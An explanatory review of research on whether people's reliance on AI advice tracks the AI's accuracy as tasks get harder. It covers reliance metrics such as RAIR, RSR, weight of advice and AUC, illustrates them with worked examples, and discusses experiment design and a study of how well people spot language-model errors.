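# Does human reliance on AI track its accuracy as tasks get harder?

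## What it means for reliance on AI to track its accuracy

A person who asks an AI system for advice has to decide whether to accept each answer. Suppose a man buying a house asks a chatbot what a 10 per cent deposit on £285,000 comes to. It answers £28,500, which he can check by moving a decimal point. He then uploads a photograph of a crack in the back wall and asks whether the foundations are moving. The chatbot answers just as fluently that the crack is cosmetic, but he isn't a surveyor and can't tell from the answer whether it is right.

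People do best when they accept a chatbot's correct answers and use their own judgment when it is wrong. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction call this appropriate reliance, and they have struggled to produce it, even in the laboratory. Does people's reliance on AI follow its accuracy as tasks get harder? And when people cannot easily check an answer, does anything, such as a display of the AI's confidence, an explanation, or a second opinion, make them defer in the right cases?

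### Four outcomes

Reliance means accepting an AI's answer or letting it change one's own. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it strictly as behaviour, separate from any feeling or attitude. They have good reason to. People also lean on a system to save time or cut their workload, so a survey question about trust can miss what they actually do. For any single answer there are four possibilities:

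| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu use the same grid in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, but call the bottom-right cell "correct self-reliance". *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls overreliance "detrimental adherence" and underreliance "detrimental overriding". It also points out that in yes-or-no tasks with fixed advice, people can reach a correct decision only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice, so the share of appropriate decisions equals the accuracy of the person and the AI together. With more than two possible answers, the two can differ, because someone can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

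The grid leaves out what the person thought beforehand. If the house buyer already believed the crack was harmless, and the chatbot wrongly agreed with him, it is odd to blame the chatbot for his mistake. Researchers count such cases differently, so two papers can report different rates of overreliance from the same behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance. Ten others look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both, because a person who agrees with the AI may already have had the same answer. The other two sort decisions by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

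A deeper problem is that judging a decision by its outcome can count a sensible choice as a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time, working with an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure, it is sensible to accept the AI's answer. But if that answer is the one in 100,000 that is wrong, the decision still counts as overreliance in the grid. Fok and Weld therefore separate outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the particular answer was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Most experiments grade by outcome, which is reasonable over hundreds of answers because good strategies produce good outcomes on average. But the man with the cracked wall will not learn the outcome for years, if ever, so he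 can only choose a good strategy. For that he needs some idea of how accurate the chatbot is on questions about cracks, rather than on questions in general.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user who gives each answer a 70 per cent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, because her estimate matches the actual share of right answers. She may still have no idea which 70 are right. If she accepts 70 answers at random, she will on average accept 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones, and reject 21 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Her decision is then appropriate for 58 of the 100 answers, compared with 70 if she had accepted them all.

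Another user might also accept 70 answers, but exactly the 70 that are right. His acceptance rate matches hers, but all 100 of his decisions are appropriate. Unlike her, he has discrimination, the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall rate of acceptance.

Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating how much people rely on AI with how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Making people warier of everything the AI produces will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, because they will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. They will be no better at telling the two apart, but a researcher who measures only overreliance will see a success. This is a real risk, since of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance under that name and only eight measured underreliance.

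A person might know that a chatbot is better at percentages than at masonry, and trust it less on masonry. Their reliance then tracks accuracy from one level of difficulty to the next. This is useful, but it doesn't help them decide which of the chatbot's answers about masonry to believe. For that, they must tell right answers from wrong ones when all of them are equally hard to judge.

### Four things people call difficulty

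"Hard" can mean at least four things in this literature, and an experiment on one of them need not say much about the others.

Effort difficulty comes from the work needed to reach an answer that is clear once found. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) includes a pair of tasks that differ in this way: name one Olympic medallist, then name five. It is clear what counts as a correct answer to either, but the longer list takes more work. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) measure something close to this by counting the pieces of information a person must take in and the steps they must carry out, and noting any changes in either along the way. Their measure deliberately ignores who is doing the task, so it captures complexity but not how difficult the task feels.

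Ambiguity difficulty is a different kind of difficulty, in which several answers seem plausible however long a person studies the task. For example, a reader deciding whether a one-sentence sarcastic online comment counts as toxic may be no surer after an hour.

Researchers also call an item hard when its unaided baseline is low, meaning that people working alone tend to get it wrong. Such items often take effort or are ambiguous, but they don't have to be. Plenty of people say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, even though the question takes a second and has one undisputed answer, Canberra. Conversely, adding up forty numbers by hand is tedious, but most careful people can get it right.

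Finally, an item may be hard for the AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier", on which AI systems fail at some things people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. In one of its examples, systems that can summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages fail to count the letters in common words. The particular failures change with new models, but while the frontier stays jagged, a person who judges the AI's likely accuracy by how hard the question feels will sometimes be badly wrong.

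A task can be difficult for an AI in the sense that the AI is less confident or in the sense that it is less accurate, and the two don't always coincide. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models often default to confident, fluent text and do not reliably express uncertainty. The items on which an AI shows the least confidence therefore only partly match the items it gets wrong, and how closely they match depends on the system.

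### Hard to solve, easy to check

None of these four determines how much work it takes to check an answer. Fok and Weld give the example of someone who wants to know whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person can solve the maze themselves, in which case the AI has saved no work, trust the answer blindly, or ignore it. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check takes time proportional to the path's length, even if finding the path took a long search.

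Graph colouring, a problem in computer science, shows the same pattern. It can take a very long time to work out whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring link by link.

Checking a proposed answer can be easier than solving the task but leave part of it unsettled. If a drawn path runs through a wall, that path is bad, but another may exist. People also may not check even when checking is easy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six case citations invented by a language model. A search of a legal database would have exposed all six.

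Still, mazes are unusual. Fok and Weld argue that in most decision tasks the answer is hard to verify, whatever explanation comes with it. One of their examples is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. An AI can show which facts weighed most in its prediction, but this hardly helps the reader know whether the prediction is right. Their argument is strong for predictions about the future, because no fact yet exists to check them against. It is weaker for questions like the one about the crack, which a surveyor could settle for a fee. Checking that answer is expensive but possible, so the person has to decide whether it is worth the money.

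### Why the hardest items matter most

Most of the possible gain from AI advice is on items that people do badly on by themselves. If people working alone are right 95 per cent of the time, even a perfect AI can raise their accuracy by only five percentage points, compared with fifty if they are right half the time.

People are also least able to judge the advice on those items. They usually catch an AI's mistake by noticing that it conflicts with something they know, and they know less about hard items. Salimzadeh and colleagues describe the same problem with complex tasks, which increase people's need for help while making the AI's errors harder to spot. In a later experiment, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (*Dealing with Uncertainty*, 2024) found that people relied on AI more, and less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain.

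Passi and colleagues report that people who cannot check an answer often take its fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. A language model can produce long, fluent answers quickly whether it is right or wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit they didn't know when AI advice was available, even when the advice was wrong and money depended on their accuracy.

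How much people should rely on AI for hard questions depends on how accurate it is on those questions and whether they have any usable sign of which answers are wrong. Difficulty alone doesn't justify more suspicion. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time on questions that people get right 50 per cent of the time, rejecting its answers on a hunch will mostly make results worse, and underreliance becomes the more harmful error.

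An average over all items can hide poor reliance on the hard ones. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are easy, and people handle the AI's advice well on all of them but do no better than a coin toss on the other 20. Their overall score is 90 per cent, but it is almost no guide to how well they handle advice on the questions for which they needed the AI.

### Where the idea comes from, and what it has left out

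Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between misuse and disuse of automation, such as autopilots and alarms. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, because designers often set alarm thresholds without accounting for how rare the real danger is, and operators learn to ignore the alarms. The current terms "overreliance" and "underreliance" derive closely from this distinction.

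Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, asked what would keep people from relying on automation too much or too little. They open with examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argued that trust should match what the automation can do. They treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

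They divided that match into calibration, resolution and specificity. They use calibration to mean the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust, which is the concern as tasks get harder. Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it concerns levels of capability rather than single answers. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

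Most experiments from the past two decades have not varied task difficulty. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers and compared their tasks by risk, required expertise, subjectivity, and whether the AI was imitating human judgement or finding patterns people had missed. Subjectivity overlaps with ambiguity, and expertise has some bearing on how well people do alone, but difficulty was not one of the four. Salimzadeh and colleagues later looked for difficulty directly in 127 articles published between January 2019 and August 2022, and they cite three that took task complexity into account in designing the task.

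The 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, whose searches ran to December 2025, still describes task difficulty as "often not considered" when researchers measure appropriate reliance. They base this more on the 2023 count than on a new count of their own, but their corpus is consistent with it. The entry for task difficulty in their table of common interventions and influences cites two of the 22 studies.

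## How reliance is measured at each level of difficulty

The most direct way to measure reliance is to count how many of an AI's answers people accept. The count means little until the researcher splits it by whether the AI was right:

$$\text{acceptance of right answers} = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

$$\text{acceptance of wrong answers} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

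A simple measure of discrimination is the percentage of right answers a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, as does someone who decides by coin toss, on average. A perfect score is 100 percentage points, which requires accepting every right answer and rejecting every wrong one.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show what can go wrong when a study covers easy and hard questions together.

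| Questions | AI accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 95% | 98% | 20% | 94% | 78 points |
| 100 medium | 80% | 95% | 50% | 86% | 45 points |
| 100 hard | 60% | 92% | 85% | 89% | 7 points |
| All 300 | 78% | 95% | 69% | 90% | 26 points |

People accept 94 per cent of the AI's answers to easy questions and 89 per cent of its answers to hard ones. Acceptance falls by only five points, while the AI's accuracy falls by 35. Discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, falls from 78 points to 7, so people accept wrong answers to hard questions almost as often as right ones.

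People are good at spotting errors on easy questions but very bad at it on hard ones, which account for 34 of the 45 wrong answers they accept. The bottom row combines these results, so its acceptance rates of 95 per cent for right answers and 69 per cent for wrong ones suggest a modest ability to spot errors overall.

The share of appropriate decisions can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that adding explanations to AI advice raised that share by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart. If an AI is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong, will raise the share of appropriate decisions.

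Acceptance is also hard to count when the AI's output is a draft or a plan, because people may keep only part of it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the text a person adopts, and grading reliance by whether the person got what they needed. Under this definition, a person overrelies when they rely on the AI and don't get what they needed. For advice and planning, the researcher may have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

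### Switching after a first answer

Acceptance rates don't separate a person whom the AI convinced from one who would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get round this by asking for two answers. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Two ratios summarise what they do. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people correct their own mistake when the AI is right:

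$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, AI right, right at the end}}{\text{wrong at first, AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right at first, AI wrong, right at the end}}{\text{right at first, AI wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1. Cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start drop out.

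Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 199 people who had to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong about eight of them. Half the participants saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. RAIR was 30 per cent without highlighting and 39 per cent with it. RSR was 72 per cent without highlighting and 69 per cent with it, a difference well within chance.

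They concluded that highlighting did more than make people rely on the AI more often, because more frequent reliance alone would also have reduced RSR significantly. That conclusion is too strong. Each RSR figure has a standard error of about three points, so the data would still fit a true drop of ten points, which is as large as the rise in RAIR.

The problem with RSR is that few cases count towards it. Participants were right at first about 55 per cent of the time, so only four or five of the eight reviews the AI got wrong entered each person's ratio. Hard items would leave far fewer. If people are right at first on 20 per cent of hard questions, and the AI is wrong on four out of ten, each person contributes 0.8 of a case on average. About four people in ten would contribute none and so would have no RSR.

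The people who do contribute are also unusual, because anyone who gets a hard question right unaided either knows more than most or guessed luckily. RSR counts keeping a lucky guess the same as keeping an answer based on knowledge. A high RSR on hard items may therefore come from a few experts, while a low one may come from many people who guessed.

Estimates are often imprecise even when results are not split by difficulty. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) estimated that explanations with similar examples raised RAIR by 0.3 to 32.9 per cent compared with explanations listing the features that mattered most to the AI. They lowered RSR by 1.0 to 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. These results suggest that people relied on the AI more when shown examples, but the ranges are too wide to show whether the effects were small or large.

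### Weight of advice

Numerical answers allow a finer measure, because people can move part of the way towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

Suppose a woman guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants. An AI tells her 600,000, and she settles on 460,000. She has moved 60,000 of the 200,000 between her guess and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that 0.3 is also the typical average in studies of advice-taking, but warns that such an average can hide a mixture of strategies. If seven people out of ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the average is 0.3, although nobody moved 30 per cent of the way.

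People follow advice more closely when the adviser is described as better. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality.

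People give advice more weight when the task is hard. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found this by comparing easy and difficult estimates. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found in three experiments that people relied more on an algorithm's advice for difficult questions than for easy ones.

Weight of advice can't show whether people should rely more on advice for hard questions, because the formula doesn't include the true answer. The woman's weight of advice is 0.3 whether the city has 590,000 inhabitants, in which case she should have moved much further, or 410,000, in which case she moved too far. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, a rational person would give advice a weight of about 0.5 when the adviser is as accurate as they are, and more as the adviser's lead grows. Extra weight on hard questions is therefore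 right if the AI's lead over the person is larger there. That lead can grow even while the AI gets less accurate, as long as people's accuracy falls faster.

Excluded answers can also distort comparisons between easy and hard questions. The formula divides by zero when the first answer equals the advice, and it makes little sense when the final answer falls outside the range between the two. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* discarded about 3 per cent of its cases because the final answer fell outside that range, and 16 more trials because participants had already given the advised answer. These losses are small, but they may differ between easy and hard questions. When the advice is good, people's first answers match it more often on easy questions, so those questions lose more of the cases in which people were already right. First answers were also further from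 the advice on difficult tasks in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, though the paper's result held whether or not it adjusted for the distance.

### Bids and ratings

Researchers can also measure reliance by how much people will pay to use AI. Anthis and colleagues had participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task and earn $0.50 if they succeeded. They used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which the experimenter draws a price at random and anyone who bid at least that much buys at the drawn price. A person's bid decides whether they buy but not what they pay, so they do best to bid what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about average winnings and bids $0.25 must think success is about 50 per cent likely.

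Dividing the bids at each level of difficulty by 50 cents gives expected success rates, which researchers can compare with the actual ones. Willingness to pay is therefore a good measure of whether expectations follow accuracy. It doesn't measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because they bid before seeing any. A low bid on a hard task is also ambiguous, because the bidder may doubt the AI, doubt their own ability to use it, or dislike gambling.

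For discrimination, researchers can ask people to rate how likely each of the AI's answers is to be right. They can then plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It shows the share of right answers a person would accept against the share of wrong ones, as the rating required for acceptance moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve (AUC) has a simple meaning:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{right answer rated above wrong one}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{equal ratings})$$

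The AUC compares how much people rely on one right and one wrong AI answer, each drawn at random. An AUC of 0.5 means their reliance doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly. If people can only accept or reject an answer, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between the acceptance rate for right answers and the rate for wrong ones. In the worked example, the AUC falls from 0.89 on easy questions to about 0.73 on medium ones and 0.54 on hard ones.

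An AUC for the whole test can be misleading. Someone who knows only the AI's exact accuracy at each level would rate every easy answer 95, every medium answer 80 and every hard answer 60. Within each level her AUC is 0.5, because she gives right and wrong answers the same rating. Over all 300 questions it is 0.73, because the easy answers, which she rates higher, are more often right.

AUC also doesn't measure what people do with their ratings. A person could rank the AI's answers to hard questions quite well and still accept them all.

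### When accepting everything is the best policy

On hard questions, accepting every AI answer can be the best that a person can do. On 1,000 hard questions from the worked example, each with several possible answers, the AI gets 600 right and people working alone get 500 right. If they accept every AI answer, they get 600 right.

They actually accept 552 of the AI's right answers and 340 of its wrong ones. They reject the other 48 right answers, which all become mistakes because any different answer is wrong. They also reject 60 wrong answers, but if they are right only half the time when they answer for themselves, they fix just 30. They end up with 582 right answers, 18 fewer than if they had accepted everything the AI said, even though they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than chance.

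In a yes-or-no task, all 60 rejections of wrong answers would produce right ones, so the total would be 612. Even a little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would then help.

Someone with no discrimination can't gain even in a yes-or-no task. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove this for any AI that is right more than half the time. If the AI's accuracy is $p$ and the person accepts a share $A$ of its answers at random, their expected accuracy is

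$$A\,p + (1-A)(1-p)$$

which reaches its maximum, $p$, when they accept everything. Random rejection is also most costly where the AI is best. Rejecting ten more answers in 100 loses nine right decisions on easy questions, where the AI is 95 per cent accurate, but only two on hard ones, where it is 60 per cent accurate.

On the hard questions, grading outcomes and grading strategies can give different results. A person who accepts every answer overrelies 400 times if graded by outcome, but may not overrely at all if graded by strategy, because they expect the AI to do better than they would. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details. An AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one does. Graded by outcome, accepting the AI's advice was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

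Reliance that scores well when graded by outcome doesn't guarantee good results, either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Its explanations let them check every answer, so both accept the right ones and answer for themselves otherwise. Graded by outcome, both rely on the AI almost perfectly. But Avery is right 80 per cent of the time alone and Blake 50 per cent, so with the AI's help Avery is right 82 per cent of the time and Blake 55 per cent.

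The weakness of grading by strategy is that someone has to decide what the person could reasonably have expected, which Fok and Weld point out depends on the information used. A photographer who knows only that a camera's automatic exposure usually works should leave it on, but one who also knows that it fails in snow should override it there. Likewise, someone who knows only that the AI gets 60 per cent of hard questions right should accept all its answers to them, but someone who has a reliable warning sign should reject the answers that carry it. A researcher therefore can't grade strategies on hard items without knowing how accurate people are on those items without the AI, how accurate the AI is, and what signs of error were available.

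### Relying too much or relying on the wrong answers

Counting outcomes can make the same behaviour look like both overreliance and underreliance. In the example with 1,000 hard questions, people make 418 mistakes, 340 of them by accepting wrong answers, which looks like overreliance. But they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every AI answer, which looks like underreliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published research and proposed a way out. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

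$$\gamma = P(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own answer})$$

They then compare four scores. The baseline, $R_0$, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. The benchmark, $R$, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the person's answer and the AI's on each question. $B$ is what people actually score. The remaining score, $R^m$, belongs to an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as people did, but may choose the best questions on which to do so. From these they calculate two losses:

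$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss is the performance lost when people follow the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost when they follow it on the wrong questions.

On the hard questions, accepting every AI answer would score 600, which is the baseline. The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, so that alone they would correctly answer 200 of the 400 questions the AI got wrong. An ideal decision-maker who always knew which answer was better would then score 800. People rejected 108 answers. If they had rejected the AI only on questions where it was wrong and they were right, they would have scored 708, but they scored 582. Reliance loss is (800 − 708) / 200, or 0.46, and discrimination loss is (708 − 582) / 200, or 0.63. The two losses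 add up to more than 1 because people scored below the baseline.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original researchers had suspected, but correcting this would have improved their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so a general warning about its accuracy would probably not have helped much.

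The method's benchmark is a weakness on hard items. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues assume that an ideal decision-maker can always work out the correct answer from the information provided. They describe this as an upper bound, and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. But on a hard question, there may be nothing on the screen that shows whether the AI is right. In the example, the best achievable score would then be 600 rather than 800, the same as the baseline, so both formulas would divide by zero.

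The losses also have to be read together. A person who accepts all 1,000 answers has a discrimination loss of zero even if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because accepting everything leaves no choice of which answers to accept. The method therefore counts the whole shortfall as reliance loss.

A related measure is regret, the value a person loses by not choosing the option with the best expected result. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, used a computer simulation to show how far regret can diverge from overreliance. In each run, 400 simulated users repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or accept it after checking, updating their trust as they went.

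| Simulated hard tasks | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI | 0.119 | 0.441 |
| Poor AI | 0.280 | 0.167 |

The poor AI caused more overreliance, but the good AI caused more regret. Biswas explains that users of the good AI rarely used their own judgment even when it was better, while users of the poor AI lost little by relying on it because they were also bad at the tasks alone. The amounts of overreliance and regret depend on the costs that Biswas assigned to solving and checking, so they are not predictions about real users. But the two measures can differ without the simulation. If accepting the AI's answer is always the best option, a user who always accepts has no regret. If those answers are fully right 80 per cent of the time, half right 10 per cent of the time and wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same user scores 0.15 on Biswas's measure of overreliance, which counts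 a half-right answer as half an error.

### What an experiment needs

To find out whether reliance tracks accuracy as tasks get harder, researchers first need to measure how accurately people answer each question without AI. Otherwise they can't tell whether people were wrong because of the AI or because the question was hard.

Researchers can get a baseline by asking each participant for a first answer, as 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did in at least part of their work. But answering first can change how people use the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to their first answer, and that in much real work they never give one. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest that was run both with and without a first answer. Answering first brought people's reliance closer to the right level but left them slightly worse at telling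 cases apart. Using a separate group that works without AI as the baseline avoids this problem, but then the researcher doesn't know what any particular participant would have said without AI, and can't calculate RAIR or RSR. A study with enough resources should use both baselines.

The AI's accuracy also has to vary with difficulty. Many experiments hold it fixed, often by choosing items so that the AI is right on a set share of them. If an AI is 70 per cent accurate on both easy and hard questions, people have no change in accuracy to follow. People might accept fewer answers to hard questions because they have noticed that the AI gets worse, or because hard questions make them nervous, but the first explanation can be correct only in an experiment where the AI does get worse.

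Each level of difficulty then needs both right and wrong answers from the AI, with enough wrong ones for a reliable estimate. Estimating how often people accept wrong answers to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 independent judgments of wrong answers. To get that many, researchers would need 250 judgments in total on hard questions if the AI is 60 per cent accurate on them, and 2,000 on easy questions if it is 95 per cent accurate. The judgments should also cover many different questions, because 100 judgments of the same wrong answer would mostly measure how convincing that answer is.

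Researchers can save effort by including extra wrong answers on easy questions. To correct for this, they measure separately how often participants accept right and wrong answers, then weight the two rates by the AI's normal accuracy. This works only if the extra errors don't change how participants behave. If participants get feedback after each question, they will notice that the AI keeps failing on easy questions and stop trusting it there.

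*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, meets some of these requirements. Cao plans to recruit about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States. Each will complete eight reasoning and decision-making tasks, some easy and some difficult, with AI recommendations that are sometimes incorrect. If the schedule is balanced, each person will complete about two tasks for each of the four combinations of difficulty and correctness, which gives about 1,200 answers per combination. That is enough to estimate averages across the group, but two answers per person are too few to describe any individual.

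The main outcome is whether people's final answers are correct, and the public registration describes no condition without AI. This could make the results hard to interpret. Suppose people given wrong recommendations are right 70 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 30 per cent on difficult ones. If they would have scored 90 and 50 per cent without AI, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 points in both cases, but without those baselines it could seem to do more damage on difficult tasks.

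A balanced schedule would also make the AI right half the time at both difficulty levels. Cao could then test whether people get worse at telling right advice from wrong as tasks get harder, but not whether they notice when the AI becomes less accurate.

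## Judging language-model answers from easy to hard without help

In many reliance experiments, the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) instead used language models' actual answers to thousands of questions, from trivial to nearly impossible, and tested whether ordinary people could spot the mistakes.

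The study covered 32 language models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience. The newest, including two versions of GPT-4, date from 2023, so the human results are of more lasting interest than the models' error rates. Participants had to judge whether a model's answer was right without a confidence score, explanation or second opinion.

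### Five tasks on one scale

| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty | Easier example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (score 35) | A 22-digit number plus a 20-digit one (99) |
| Anagrams | Unscramble 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "efe" (18) | "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) |
| City geography | Name the largest city within a set distance of another | How obscure the starting city is | Near Toronto (92) | Near Akil (over 99) |
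| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions | People's ratings | What light does in a diamond (37) | Missing reagents in a reaction (over 99) |
| Text transformations | Reformat or rework given information | Word counts, plus the number of single-character edits | Pull the domain out of an email address (39) | List a patient's drugs alphabetically from a case history (65) |

Each score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of ordinary people that other ordinary people would expect to fail the question. To produce the scores, Zhou and colleagues recorded in a first survey how hard people thought questions were and how well they did when they tried to solve some. For four of the tasks, they then chose the countable feature that best matched people's expectations. For science, they combined two existing sets of human ratings. They used a logistic function, which draws an S-shaped curve, to convert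 each measure into a score.

The paper's three anagram examples show how this works. Their scores all fit

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.376\,(n - 6.96)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of letters. A seven-letter anagram such as "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50, and each extra letter raises the odds of failure by about 46 per cent.

The tasks share a scale but cover different ranges of it. Most people have heard of Toronto, yet the question about its surroundings scores 92, so people may expect to get even an "easy" city question wrong nine times out of ten. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that scores are high on some tasks because most participants were not experts, and they warn against reading much into small differences.

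All five tasks have an answer key. They are hard because they take effort or because people lack the knowledge, rather than because they are ambiguous, so the results may not carry over to questions on which informed people disagree.

### Easy questions were not safe

The models became less accurate as the difficulty score rose. The correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition, so people could use their sense of a question's difficulty to judge how likely the model was to answer it correctly.

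But the models also made errors on easy questions, where people would expect hardly any. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty.

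An unreliable model can still be safe to use if people notice its mistakes. In the second survey, participants marked each output as correct, incorrect or "avoidant" (not really an answer), or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to mark a wrong answer correct. Zhou and colleagues plotted how often people did this at each level of difficulty, looking for a safe operating region where users would miss few wrong answers.

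A region can be safe either because people catch most of the wrong answers or because few answers are wrong. If 30 answers in 100 are wrong and people catch 27, they miss three. They also miss three if only five in 100 are wrong and they catch two.

Two of the five tasks had a safe region, which covered only the easy sums in the addition task but a wider range of difficulty in anagrams. For cities, science and text transformations, people missed too many wrong answers even at the easy end. The paper plots the rates for each task and difficulty level and describes them without percentages. Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10 and 40 per cent of the answers across the survey as a whole. According to the paper's abstract, the newer models had no area of low difficulty where either the model didn't err or people could spot the errors. This slightly overstates the findings,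 given the results for easy sums, anagrams and GPT-4's science answers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to answers being easy to check, and the difference between them fits this explanation. To check that "elmtweoascnednkg" makes "acknowledgements", a reader only has to match up the letters, even if the word would have taken a long time to find. To check a sum by hand, they have to do it again, so harder sums are also harder to check. To check an answer about the largest city near Akil, most people would need a map and a list of populations. Easy checking protected people from wrong answers, but questions with low difficulty scores weren't always easy to check.

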